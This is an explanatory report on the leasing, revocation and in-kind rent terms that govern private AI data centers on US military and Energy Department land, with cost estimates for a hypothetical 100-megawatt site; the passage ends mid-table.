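# Wartime Government Claims on Private AI Data Centers Built on Federal Land

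## Who owns what in a private data center on federal land

Since 2025, the US government has offered private companies land on military bases and at Energy Department sites to build and run their own AI data centers. An AI data center is one or more buildings that hold specialized chips called accelerators, most commonly GPUs, along with the power, cooling and networking equipment they need. Compute is the capacity of this equipment to train and run AI models. Under the federal offers, the company pays for construction, pays rent to the government, and sells most of the compute to commercial customers.

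President Trump set the policy in two executive orders, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Order 14179, 23 January 2025) and "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" (Order 14318, 23 July 2025). In the second, he told the military to "identify suitable sites on military installations" and lease land to developers, according to *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, an In These Times feature critical of the program.

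The government already owns the land under these data centers, but the things inside them have different owners. Even in a war or a lesser national emergency, a right over one part of a site does not automatically extend to the others. Ending a lease, for example, would return the land to the government but would not by itself provide a trained AI model or anyone who knows how to run the cooling.

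### The layers

Private data centers on military land are usually built under an enhanced use lease. This is a long lease, made under 10 U.S.C. 2667, of land that a military department keeps but does not currently need. The company that signs the lease and builds the data center is the lessee. The cloud company or AI developer that rents the capacity is the lessee's compute customer.

| Layer | Usual owner |
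|---|---|
| Land | The federal government |
| Building | The lessee |
| Power plant | The lessee, a separate power company or the local utility |
| Accelerators | The lessee or the compute customer |
| Right to use the accelerators | The compute customer, by contract with the lessee |
| Model weights and data | The AI developer and its own users |
| Staff | No owner; they work for the lessee, the customer or contractors |

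Only the first row is the same everywhere. The U.S. Air Force states in *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* that private companies will own the centers on its bases and will pay to build, run and maintain them. The Army has left ownership more open. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that local property tax on the planned center at Fort Bliss, in El Paso, would depend partly on whether the developer or the Army ended up owning the buildings. States and localities cannot tax the federal land, but section 2667 lets them tax the lessee's interest in it.

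Even when the lessee owns the building outright, it has less freedom over it than it would on private land. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that the Army can inspect the site under its leases, and that the developer has to restore the land when the lease ends. Private ground leases usually have narrower versions of both provisions.

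The power plant is the part of the site most likely to have a separate owner. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the Army's leases will let developers build and operate power and water systems on site. But at Fort Bliss, Army officials told reporters in April that they had not decided whether the local utility, El Paso Electric, or an independent power producer would build the generation, and El Paso Electric did not know whether the site would connect to its grid. If the utility owns the plant, a government that takes over the data center in wartime still has to arrange its electricity with the utility. If the lessee owns a plant cut off from the grid, the government may want the electricity even when it has no use for the chips.

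A data center company can own the accelerators and sell time on them, or it can rent out a powered, cooled building to a tenant that brings its own chips. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) describes a large private lease in which Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner moving into AI, leased a Texas data center to an unnamed company for at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, or roughly $650 million a year. The total could reach $25.1 billion if the tenant takes up all three of its five-year extensions. A customer with that much committed has a stake in the site comparable to the builder's, and would also lose money if the government displaced it.

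The Army chose Carlyle, an investment firm, for Fort Bliss. The Texas Tribune describes a plan in which Carlyle uses most of the capacity "for its business needs". An investment firm has little obvious use for that much compute, so Carlyle would presumably rent it out, and the renters may well own the most valuable things on the site.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, normally belong to the developer that trained it, and the data passing through belongs to the developer or its users. Unlike everything else in the table, weights can be copied and kept elsewhere by the developer, so whoever ends up with the chips may not find a model worth running on them.

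The Air Force says it will try to move the base fence so that workers can reach the data center without passing through base security. These workers could then rarely meet military personnel, even though they work on base land. Where the site does not allow the fence to be moved, workers will have to meet the base's entry requirements.

### The programs in December 2026

The Air Force made the first of the current military offers on 15 October 2025, covering land at Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. The centers "will primarily support commercial use", and the department is "neither requiring nor guaranteeing" that it will use any of them itself. If an Air Force unit wanted to buy computing there, it would negotiate a separate agreement outside the lease. The lease therefore sets the government's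 rights as landlord, while any rights it has as a customer come from what it buys under the usual procurement rules.

Interest from industry has been patchy. Miller announced on behalf of Arnold, in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, that companies in the selection process had told the Air Force they would not bid for the base's parcels; the deadline was 29 May. The Air Force does not appear to have named a developer for any of the other four bases. It has also offered about 4,700 acres in Alaska, in twelve parcels at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* dates this second offer to 10 April 2026. Under the terms described in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*, the developer is again responsible for financing,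 permits, construction and operation. The Air Force does not appear to have named a developer in Alaska either.

On 26 March 2026, the Army conditionally selected two companies for exclusive negotiations: Carlyle, for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center operator held by funds of the investment firms KKR and BlackRock, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would be responsible for everything from financing to eventual decommissioning, and the Army projects first operations in fiscal year 2027 at Fort Bliss and 2029 at Dugway (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) gives the lease term as 50 years.

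The size of these data centers is less certain than the acreage suggests. In April, Army officials spoke of about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by the end of 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2029, which is more than El Paso Electric's total generating capacity of about 2.9 gigawatts. A month later, the local member of Congress had heard figures approaching 2.5 gigawatts (Escobar 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*, citing the Financial Times, puts the cost at $2 billion per project. That could hardly pay for 3 gigawatts, since Meta's 1-gigawatt center across town costs about $10 billion, so the figure probably covers only a first phase.

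The Army also talks about its sites differently from the Air Force. Dan Driscoll, the Secretary of the Army, called AI "a strategic asset" when announcing the selections. Under the plan reported in April for Fort Bliss, the military would get a more secure portion of the center for its own work. Most of the capacity would still be commercial, but the Army would use the site from the start, which the Air Force says it does not currently contemplate doing on its own bases.

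The reports cited here show no signed lease for Fort Bliss or Dugway. In March the Army said the Fort Bliss deal was "not yet final". In May, according to Escobar, the term sheet was still unsigned, and an environmental review would follow and finish before the end of the year. Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje (2026), in *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*, still called the project "planned" in mid-October. Banta (2026), in *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County*, found on 6 December that the county listed the Dugway project as conditional and that there was no final deal.

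The In These Times article of 7 December, however, states that Carlyle has leased the Fort Bliss land. It draws on a Military.com reporter who counts two of the military's projects as "real deals". If the second is Dugway, as seems likely, the term covers conditional selections, and the Fort Bliss lease may be only a conditional selection too. Alternatively, the Army and Carlyle may have signed a lease in the autumn without announcing it. Neither has confirmed one, so it is safer to assume that the Army is still negotiating its first data center leases, which would mean that the terms on wartime use are still open.

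In late November the Army opened a much wider round. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists nine sites:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

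Fort Hood and Fort Bragg were also in the Army's earlier solicitations, alongside Fort Bliss and Dugway, but the Army announced no developer for either in March. The new leases run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and proposals are due by 18 January 2027. The Army prefers a power plant together with a data center, will consider a power plant alone, and will reject a data center alone. It also wants the leased site to be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it going for at least 14 days. These preferences suggest that the Army wants electricity at least as much as computing.

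The Energy Department leases land under different laws, the Atomic Energy Act and the act that created the department, so it does not necessarily have every right that section 2667 gives a military landlord. Doran and colleagues describe four solicitations, for land at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Savannah River Site and the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky. The Navy is at an earlier stage. Nieberg (2026) reports in *As Navy takes heat over San Diego data center pitch* that the Navy's redevelopment of a campus in downtown San Diego may include a data center.

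Together, the Air Force and Army offers cover 19 installations, and the Energy Department adds four sites. These sites are separate from the computing the military intends to own outright, for which the Pentagon has requested close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the news site DefenseScoop.

### The example site

Because so few terms are settled, it helps to test each kind of government claim on one imaginary site, a 100-megawatt data center on 300 acres of leased military land. Both figures are modest. The Air Force will consider a project built in phases only if it reaches 100 megawatts in a reasonable time, and the Army's target for the first phase at Fort Bliss is also 100 megawatts. The acreage is somewhat larger than that of a parcel at Fort Hood, which the Texas television station KXXV puts at 207 acres.

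The site holds 50,000 accelerators. That number assumes that each one draws about 2 kilowatts once its share of cooling and networking is included:

50,000 accelerators × 2 kW = 100,000 kW = 100 MW

The lessee owns the building and the accelerators and rents all of the capacity to a single AI developer, which owns its model weights. Running continuously, the site produces 1.2 million accelerator-hours (one chip working for one hour) a day, or 438 million a year. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that comes to $3.6 million a day, or about $1.3 billion a year.

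The $3 hourly price and the 2 kilowatts per accelerator are placeholders. Real prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, and no real site sells every hour. Each $1 change in the hourly price changes the yearly total by $438 million. Three gigawatts at Fort Bliss would equal thirty of these sites, or about 1.5 million accelerators at 2 kilowatts each.

The government could make four kinds of claim on a private data center on federal land. As landlord, it can use the rights it kept in the lease, which may include ending the lease early (revocation) and collecting rent in the form of power or computing. It can issue a priority order under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which requires a company to accept government work and perform it ahead of other customers' orders. It can seize the property, or the use of it, without the owner's consent, but the Fifth Amendment then requires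 it to pay just compensation. It can also call on private capacity in a crisis under a standby contract, on terms the company accepted in peacetime.

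## What the government can take back under the lease

A military department that leases land under section 2667 must be able to revoke the lease at any time, unless the Secretary of that department decides otherwise. The companies that finance data centers have good reason to ask for an exception, and the law makes one easy to grant. If the department keeps this power and uses it, it gets back the land and perhaps the building, but not a working data center, because the lessee can probably take the chips away.

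### The revocation power in section 2667

Under the U.S. Code's *Leases* section, 10 U.S.C. 2667(a)(2), the Secretary may lease only property that is "not for the time needed for public use". The Air Force's Alaska offer, as reposted in SamSearch's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026), covers "underutilized" parcels on active bases, which roughly fit that condition. The condition limits what the Secretary may lease. It does not by itself end a lease when a war makes the land useful again, although "for the time" suggests that the need may return. Congress removed the condition in 2000 and restored it in 2008, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Leases*, so it applies to every data center lease now under negotiation.

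Subsection (b)(1) caps a lease at five years unless the Secretary finds that a longer one "will promote the national defense or be in the public interest". Every data center lease will need this finding. The Army is offering terms of 25 or 50 years, and the Air Force told bidders its leases could run 50 years or longer, as Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases* reports. The finding is easy to make because either ground is enough. A Secretary who thinks the rent or the growth of American AI serves the public interest does not have to claim any military benefit.

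Under subsection (b)(3), a lease "shall permit the Secretary to revoke the lease at any time", unless the Secretary determines that omitting that term will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. The same test applies to allowing a long lease, but the two decisions are separate, so a Secretary could sign a 50-year lease and keep the right to end it the following month.

Section 2667 sets no procedure for the finding and doesn't settle what happens if a lease leaves out the power and the Secretary never made the finding, so a careful lender would want to see it in writing. Congress also gets less warning under this section than it once did. Until 2008, the Secretary had to send Congress a written description of the terms of larger leases 45 days before signing. Other real estate laws may still require a report.

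If the Secretary can drop the revocation power entirely, the Secretary can presumably also keep a narrower one, such as a right to revoke only in a declared war or only after paying off the lessee's debts.

### Why lenders want the power left out

A lender to a data center on leased land expects to be repaid from the compute customer's rent. If the lessee defaults, the lender can take over and sell the lessee's interest in the site. If the government revokes the lease, the lender loses both sources of repayment. Lenders therefore normally press for a lease that the landlord can end only for the lessee's own failures, and they want the chance to fix those failures themselves before the landlord ends it.

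How much the power would cost a project depends on how likely the government is to use it. Suppose the lessee of the example site borrows $2 billion (the reported cost of each Army project) for 15 years, and lenders put the chance of revocation at 1% a year. The chance that the lease outlasts the loan is then:

0.99^15 ≈ 0.86

The lenders face a 14% chance of losing the site before the loan ends. If they expected to recover nothing in that case, they would want roughly one extra percentage point of interest, which would come to $20 million a year at first. That is less than 2% of the site's $1.3 billion in yearly sales.

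A small, known risk of revocation would make the project somewhat more expensive but still financeable, but a power to revoke "at any time" is hard to treat as a small, known risk. A new Secretary could use it in peacetime, over a dispute about noise or water. The Secretary could also threaten to use it to get a higher rent, and a lessee that has spent a billion dollars on a building it cannot move would have to take the threat seriously. Lenders have no history of revoked data center leases from which to estimate the odds.

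Investors do not seem to have focused on revocation yet. Gaon (2026), in *Military Data Centers*, a note for clients of the investment bank Academy Securities, considers 50 years a reasonable term for buildings that go out of date so quickly. Gaon warns about other features of ground leases, mainly expiry dates and rent resets, which have pushed a number of properties into distress, but does not warn about revocation, which would hurt an investor more than either. Analysts in CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* come closer to this risk, suggesting that the requirement to stay compatible with the base's mission could prove decisive.

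Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has the opposite worry. She said in Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers on its* that the government was potentially ceding land that it "will actually never get control over again". The land does come back when the lease ends, so "never" is too strong. But a 50-year lease signed in 2027 would run until 2077, and a base that had come to rely on the lessee's power plant would find it hard to evict the lessee even then. Subsection (b)(2) also allows a lease to give the lessee the first right to buy the land if the government revokes the lease in order to sell. Pettyjohn's worry is most justified where the Secretary has left the revocation power out of the lease, as the lenders want.

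### What lease documents provide

No data center lease for Fort Bliss or Dugway is public, so the best evidence on terms comes from leases and drafts for other kinds of projects.

EEI's *Lease of Real Property* (2011) is a draft lease for a power plant on a military base under section 2667. EEI is the trade association of investor-owned electric utilities, so the draft gives an idea of what a lessee asks for when its side writes the lease. The term is 45 years from the plant's completion. The military can end the lease only if the lessee commits a material breach and fails to cure it in time, or permanently stops running the plant, while the lessee can leave at any time by giving notice. If the military decides to sell the land, the lessee has the first right to buy it and can keep the lease in force if it declines.

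A department that signed these terms would have no right under the lease to take the land back in a war. To agree to them, the Secretary would need to make the (b)(3) finding, which is not among the findings recited at the top of the draft. In exchange, the utilities offered to pay part of the rent by supplying the base with electricity in an emergency. Still, the draft is an opening position, and a military lawyer might have struck out the termination clause on first reading.

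Law Insider's *Common use of Closeout Reports Clause in Contracts*, a page from an online database of contract language, reproduces a ground lease that cites an Air Force instruction and covers what happens to the buildings. The government has the right to keep any or all of the "Improvements" when the lease expires or ends early. If it does not use that right, the lessee gets time to remove them and has to pay for surveys of the land's physical and environmental condition.

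At a data center, the parties could easily disagree about what counts as an improvement. The building, transformers and cooling pipes do. Racks of accelerators can be unplugged and rolled out, so they look more like a tenant's equipment. If the compute customer owns them, the lessee could not sign them over to the government anyway. A well-drafted lease would list which items count as improvements, and the military has an interest in raising the issue before signing.

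A lease can also let the landlord re-enter temporarily. A sublease involving Tactical Air Defense Services, also on Law Insider, covers re-entry in an emergency and the division of whatever "is paid by way of damages, rent or otherwise" for that period. If the re-entry lasts beyond the end of the lease, the lessor first recovers the cost of restoring the premises, and the two sides then split the rest by time. A data center would be much easier to finance under a term like this than under one allowing revocation, because the lease, and with it the lender's collateral, survives the emergency.

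### Emergency clauses in airport leases

Leases at federally assisted airports commonly include explicit war clauses, which cover what happens to tenants if the federal government takes over the airport. The landlord at these airports is a city or an airport authority.

Many of the examples in Law Insider's *Federal Right to Reclaim* work the same way. If a federal agency takes over the airport, or the part containing the tenant's premises, "for war or national emergency" for more than 90 consecutive days, the lease ends, the tenant stops paying rent, and the airport authority owes the tenant nothing further. A shorter takeover leaves the lease in force. Some versions, including Denver's, replace war or emergency with "public purposes", which is much broader. One lease for aircraft hangars reserves the tenant's right to claim against the United States for the taking of its "improvements,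 fixtures and property".

Under other airport agreements, the lease continues. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of War or National Emergency Clause in Contracts* lets the city lease the airport to the military in wartime, suspends any conflicting terms in the tenant's agreement, and reduces the tenant's minimum payment proportionally. The broadest clause, in Law Insider's *Common use of War Powers Clause in Contracts*, makes the tenant's lease subject to any wartime rights over the airport that the United States has now or acquires later.

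These clauses decide whether the landlord or the tenant bears the loss if the federal government takes over an airport under a right created elsewhere. On a military base the landlord is the federal government, so a similar clause could create the right itself. For example, it could let the Army occupy a data center for up to 90 days in a war, with the rent suspended, and end the lease only after that.

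The drafters would have to define "emergency" carefully, because the United States has had dozens of declared national emergencies in force at once, most of them legal bases for economic sanctions. If any national emergency could trigger the clause, lenders would have little more assurance than if the government could invoke it at any time.

### Revocation at the example site

Suppose the lease for the example site keeps the full power under (b)(3) and treats the chips as the lessee's equipment, and the Secretary revokes the lease early in a war. The table shows what would happen to each part of the site.

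| Part of the site | After revocation |
|---|---|
| Land | Returns to the military department |
| Building and cooling | The government keeps them if the lease gives it the improvements; otherwise the lessee removes them |
| Power plant | The same, if the lessee owns it; a separate owner's rights depend on its own agreement |
| Accelerators | The lessee removes them |
| AI developer's right to use the accelerators | The lessee can no longer honor it at this site |
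| Model weights and data | The developer copies them elsewhere and wipes the machines |
| Staff | Free to leave; the government has to hire its own |

The lessee could empty the building quickly. If each rack holds 72 accelerators, as in one common Nvidia design, the site has about 700 racks, and removing 20 a day would take five weeks. The lessee would have a strong reason to hurry, since the site loses $3.6 million in sales each day the chips are idle. The duty to restore the land at the end of an Army lease would give the lessee another reason to remove the racks.

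The military would then have an empty building with a large power supply. To use it for computing, the military would have to buy 50,000 accelerators during a war, which would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, and find people to run them. The Air Force's bidding rules suggest that such people are scarce. According to Defense One, the rules require a developer to prove that it has built three AI data centers in the past three years, each drawing at least 100 megawatts of new power.

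Revocation makes sense when the military wants the land, for example to house mobilized troops or disperse aircraft. It could also make sense when the military wants the power plant, or wants to remove a company it no longer trusts from the base. It makes little sense when the military wants computing, because revocation destroys most of the computing capacity.

The threat of revocation could be worth more to the government than revocation itself. If moving the chips would keep them idle for six months, the lessee would lose about $657 million in sales. Giving the military a tenth of the site, or 5,000 accelerators, for a year would use 43.8 million accelerator-hours and reduce the lessee's sales by about $131 million. A lessee that believed the threat would do better to hand over the accelerators, provided its contract with the AI developer allowed it. Lenders fear this same bargaining power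 in peacetime, and the government loses it if the Secretary agrees to leave (b)(3) out of the lease.

### Control of the gates

A base commander controls who enters the base, regardless of the lease's revocation terms. In a crisis, the commander could tighten the entry requirements for a data center inside the fence or close the gates.

Closing the gates would not give the military any computing either, though it could gradually degrade the data center or perhaps force a shutdown. The developer sends work to the chips over fiber-optic cable, and a data center can run for some time with few people in it. If 1% of the accelerators needed hands-on repair each month, the example site would lose about 500 of its 50,000 in the first month. A cooling or power failure could stop the site much sooner, and a cautious operator might shut it down rather than leave it unattended.

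The commander could also stop the lessee's trucks from leaving with the chips. That would be more useful to the military, but holding someone's property for the government's use looks much more like seizure than gate security.

A lease can limit this kind of control in advance. Under the EEI draft, the two sides agree on security procedures that admit only people the lessee has authorized, and the military must give notice before an inspection. The Air Force would also give up much of its control wherever it moves the base fence. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* page does not mention how that might hurt it in a crisis.

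### What the government owes for a breach

If the lease allows revocation at any time and the Secretary follows its terms, revoking it is not a breach. The government then owes only what the lease requires, which may be nothing.

If the Secretary left the power to take back the site out of the lease and the government takes it back anyway, the lessee can sue for breach of contract. Such claims generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but normally cannot order the government to return the land. Damages are usually meant to put the lessee where it would have been had the government kept its promise. They can include lost profits that the lessee can prove with reasonable certainty, but they exclude losses it could have avoided, for instance by moving its chips to another building.

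The lessee can instead ask for its money back. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid the government $156 million for offshore leases before Congress passed a law that delayed their exploration plans. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken the contracts and had to return the payments, whether or not the companies would have found oil. This remedy would be worth less to a data center lessee, because most of its money goes into the building rather than to the government.

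The government has a defense for measures that apply to the public at large. If it rationed electricity to every data center in the country during a war, the lessee probably could not treat that as a breach of its lease. An order aimed at one lessee's site would be much harder to defend this way.

A rough figure for the example site helps show whether damages would hold the government back. Suppose a replacement building costs $1 billion, at the $10 million per megawatt implied by the reported cost of Meta's center in El Paso, and the lessee loses six months of sales:

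$1 billion + $657 million ≈ $1.7 billion

A court would subtract the costs the lessee saved in the meantime. Even without that deduction, the damages would be about 0.14% of the $1.15 trillion that the House voted to authorize for the Pentagon in fiscal 2027 (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026), a small expense for a government at war. But a 3-gigawatt site at Fort Bliss would be thirty times as large, and the same calculation gives about $50 billion. The government could also condemn the leasehold, and would then owe just compensation under the Fifth Amendment instead of contract damages.

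### Energy Department land

The default rules are different for the Energy Department's four sites. Doran and colleagues note that the department can sell, lease or otherwise dispose of land first acquired for atomic energy purposes. A provision of the Department of Energy Organization Act, 42 U.S.C. 7256, also lets it lease land at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. Leases under that provision run for up to ten years, may be renewed for longer, and can cover only land the department does not need when it signs.

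The Energy Department's leasing laws do not appear to have an equivalent of (b)(3), which puts a revocation power in military leases by default. A lessee on a military base has to ask for that power to be removed, while a lease at Oak Ridge or Savannah River includes it only if the department asks for it. Lenders would presumably prefer the Energy Department's default. The results could still be similar, because the department can refuse to lease without a right to revoke, and it has to consider its own mission needs before it offers the land.

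### Proposals in Congress

*Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026), proposed by the California Democrat John Garamendi, would have added conditions on base data centers to the annual defense policy bill. It would have required the Secretary of Defense to send the armed services committees a detailed certification at least 90 days before signing any agreement for a commercial data center. The certification would have had to state whether the contract required the military to use the center, then or "at another time", which is the closest the text comes to addressing wartime use. The Secretary would also have had to certify that the military would not reasonably need the leased area for 50 years. If the department then revoked a lease in its tenth year, it would contradict that certification but would not necessarily violate the lease.

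The amendment also mentions a "kick out" clause, but only as an item in an annual report to Congress. The first report would be due within a year after a data center began operating. The department would report whether it was considering a clause that it could use if the Secretary found an unacceptable risk to readiness or national security, or harm to the power, water or quality of life of nearby communities. The amendment would not have required any lease to contain one. The parties would have signed the lease long before the first report, so the lessee would have to agree to any new ground for eviction. Section 2667 gives the government more power by default, because the power to revoke a lease at any time already covers all of these grounds.

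Picon and Davidson (2026) report in *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* that on 4 June the House Armed Services Committee voted down Democratic amendments on data centers before approving the bill 44 to 12. Garamendi's text has the same date, so it was very probably one of those rejected. The full House passed the bill in July, but it had stalled in the Senate at that point.

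The committee did accept a Republican amendment, which Quesada (2026), in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*, describes as a measure to keep Chinese components out of data centers on bases. The Army warned that the amendment could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment, according to a Newsmax story that BenLurkin (2026), in *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*, reposted on an internet forum. If the amendment became law, a lessee that installed a banned chip might breach its lease, and even the utilities' draft allows termination for a material breach.

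Representative Sara Jacobs's bill instead addresses the signing of the lease. It would require local approval for any data center on the Navy's property in San Diego, according to Elmer (2026) in *Congress could give San Diego more say over proposed data center*.

House appropriators added language to the defense spending bill in June that requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases, and the committee approved the bill 34 to 27 (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). That scrutiny could reveal a missing revocation clause before the Army signs. But the Senate's version was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense for the fiscal year*), so the Army may well sign its first leases before any such requirement becomes law.

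## Rent paid in computing or power

A lessee can pay its rent in computing from the day the data center opens, with no need for a war or a revoked lease. But the rent covers only the land, which makes up very little of a data center's value. On plausible figures, the example site's entire rent would buy about 0.2% of the site's computing. The same rent would buy much more if the lessee paid it in electricity.

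### What the law accepts as rent

Subsection (b)(4) of section 2667 requires the lessee to pay, "in cash or in kind", at least the fair market value of the lease interest, as determined by the Secretary. In-kind consideration is rent paid in goods, works or services. The rent depends on the value of the right to use the land, not directly on the value of the chips the lessee installs there. A developer that badly wants a site can offer more than the minimum.

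Under subsection (c) of the U.S. Code section, the Secretary may accept rent in kind, including repairs, new buildings, facilities for the Secretary's use, utilities, and services related to activities on the leased land. The lessee can provide these at any property the Secretary controls. The operator of a data center at Fort Bliss could therefore pay part of its rent by repairing barracks in another state.

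Cash rent is less useful than in-kind rent in an emergency. It goes into a special Treasury account, and the department can spend it only in amounts Congress appropriates. At least half must be available for the base where it was earned. The permitted uses are mostly building, maintaining and leasing facilities and paying for utilities. They do not include computing, although the department might be able to rent a data hall as a facility. With in-kind rent, the lessee supplies the service directly, so the department does not have to wait for an appropriation.

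### Which items could cover computing

Subsection (c) has no item for computing, so computing provided as rent has to fit under a broader item. The best fit is item (F), which covers "other services relating to activities that will occur on the leased property" that the Secretary considers appropriate. Running accelerators is the main activity at a leased data center site, and the Secretary has wide discretion over what is appropriate. Item (F) probably does not cover computing from the lessee's other data centers, so the lessee would have to promise that separately. The military might want that computing if an attack damaged the data center on the base.

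Item (C), the provision of facilities for the Secretary's use, suits a separate military data hall, such as the more secure portion planned at Fort Bliss. In a crisis, the military could more easily keep control of a separately locked hall than of a share of a common pool of chips. But military construction law defines a facility as a building, structure or other improvement to land. If the same meaning applies here, item (C) covers the hall but perhaps not the accelerators inside it. A lease could cite both (C) and (F) to avoid a dispute over whether the accelerators are covered.

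Item (D) covers utility services, which must "prioritize energy resilience in the event of commercial grid outages". That wording fits electricity well, but computing would be hard to classify as a utility.

Item (I) would give the government the most if it applied. It covers "new industrial plant equipment on the leased property (including new technology)", but only if title passes to the government. The lessee could not remove chips that the government owned, even after a revocation. Item (I) probably does not cover servers, though it might cover a data center's transformers and chillers. Section 2667 does not define "industrial plant equipment", and "new technology" is broad. However, the neighboring items concern refurbishing and replacing old plant equipment, which suggests that Congress had factories in mind, and defense property rules have traditionally used "industrial plant equipment"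 for machines that shape, test or otherwise alter materials. A more natural user of item (I) would be Hanwha Defense USA, which, as The Texas Tribune reports, is to invest $1.3 billion in a munitions factory at Pine Bluff under an enhanced use lease.

If item (I) did cover servers, the government would do better to take ownership of them than to take computing time. Renting one accelerator at $3 an hour costs $26,280 a year, while buying one costs about $30,000. With $3 million in annual rent, the government could rent 114 accelerators for a year or buy 100. After five years of buying, it would own 500, though the oldest would be going out of date and all of them would need power and space.

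### What each service has asked for

| Offer | Form of rent | Claim on power | Claim on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Money, or possibly in kind | First refusal of power generated on site | None, but it may buy services |
| Army, Fort Bliss and Dugway | In kind, according to the Army | No public backup terms | A dedicated share of undisclosed size |
| Army power plants, June 2026 | In kind preferred | At least 14 days of backup for the base | None |
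| Army, November 2026 | Cash or in kind under section 2667 | Backup within one hour, for at least 14 days | No reported share |

In its October 2025 solicitation, the Department of the Air Force asked for "monetary consideration". Its later list of questions and answers allows "cash and/or in-kind consideration".

The solicitation also requires a "first right of refusal to power generation" if the developer builds a power plant. In the questions and answers, the U.S. Air Force narrows this to a right to power during a grid outage and says the two sides will negotiate separately over any power the base takes. A right of first refusal normally means an owner who is about to sell to someone else must first offer the holder the same deal. Electricity the developer uses for its own chips is not for sale, so the developer could argue that the base has a claim only on the surplus. The Air Force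 presumably wants the base to get power before the chips do in an outage, and the lease would need to make that explicit.

The U.S. Army solicitation that led to the Fort Bliss and Dugway selections called for rent in cash, in kind or both, worth at least the appraised fair market value. The Army's stated objective was "to maximize the financial return", and the published notice does not mention computing as rent. After the selections, an Army spokesperson said in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* that the Army would take no cash and would receive "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities". Bisnow describes this as a percentage of each facility's capacity, but the Army has not given the figure. CoStar lists infrastructure and electricity as other possible forms of rent.

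The Army attached a sample lease to that solicitation and told bidders that the lease's "substantive lease terms and clauses" were not open to further negotiation. But it kept the right to discuss the rent further, so the computing share may be one of the few important terms that Carlyle and CyrusOne can still negotiate, although the Army can also waive its own rules.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the Army gets a fair price. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Truthout that the developers might get a "sweetheart deal". To check, he would need both the land appraisal and the price the Army put on an accelerator-hour. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, called the in-kind option "concerning" in DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, partly because it could complicate local taxation.

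In its more recent offers, the Army mainly asks for power. In June it sought developers for power plants at seven bases in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026), each plant would normally sell to the commercial grid but have to supply the base in any outage of more than four hours. This backup power is a mandatory condition of the lease but is "not considered the primary form of rent", so the developer also owes rent. In September the Army conditionally selected three developers for six installations (Patel, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*, 2026).

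The November solicitation cuts the four hours to one. The power has to reach the host installation as well as the leased site, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). The Army's first preference for the data centers is hardened, physically isolated campuses built to the standard for Top Secret work, and its second is large AI facilities. A Top Secret campus would be easier to use in a war, but the Army would still have to pay for any computing it used beyond what it received as rent.

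The lease requires fourteen days of backup, which is also a short time for a war. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most US bases to be able to run for at least three months without outside supplies. The backup would cover about a sixth of that period, unless the plant had more fuel than the lease required.

### How much computing the rent would buy

The rents under negotiation are not public, so any estimate has to assume one. At $10,000 an acre a year, the 300 acres of the example site give:

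300 acres × $10,000 = $3 million a year

$3 million ÷ $3 per accelerator-hour = 1 million accelerator-hours

1 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 114 accelerators

That is 0.2% of the site's 50,000 accelerators, enough to run a large AI model for a headquarters staff but far too few to train one.

The amounts are somewhat larger when calculated from the actual acreages at Fort Bliss and Dugway, which the U.S. Army announced in March. The table compares each amount with 50,000 accelerators, about the number the first phase at Fort Bliss would hold.

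| Land | Rent per acre | Rent per year | Accelerators all year | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example site, 300 acres | $10,000 | $3 million | 114 | 0.2% |
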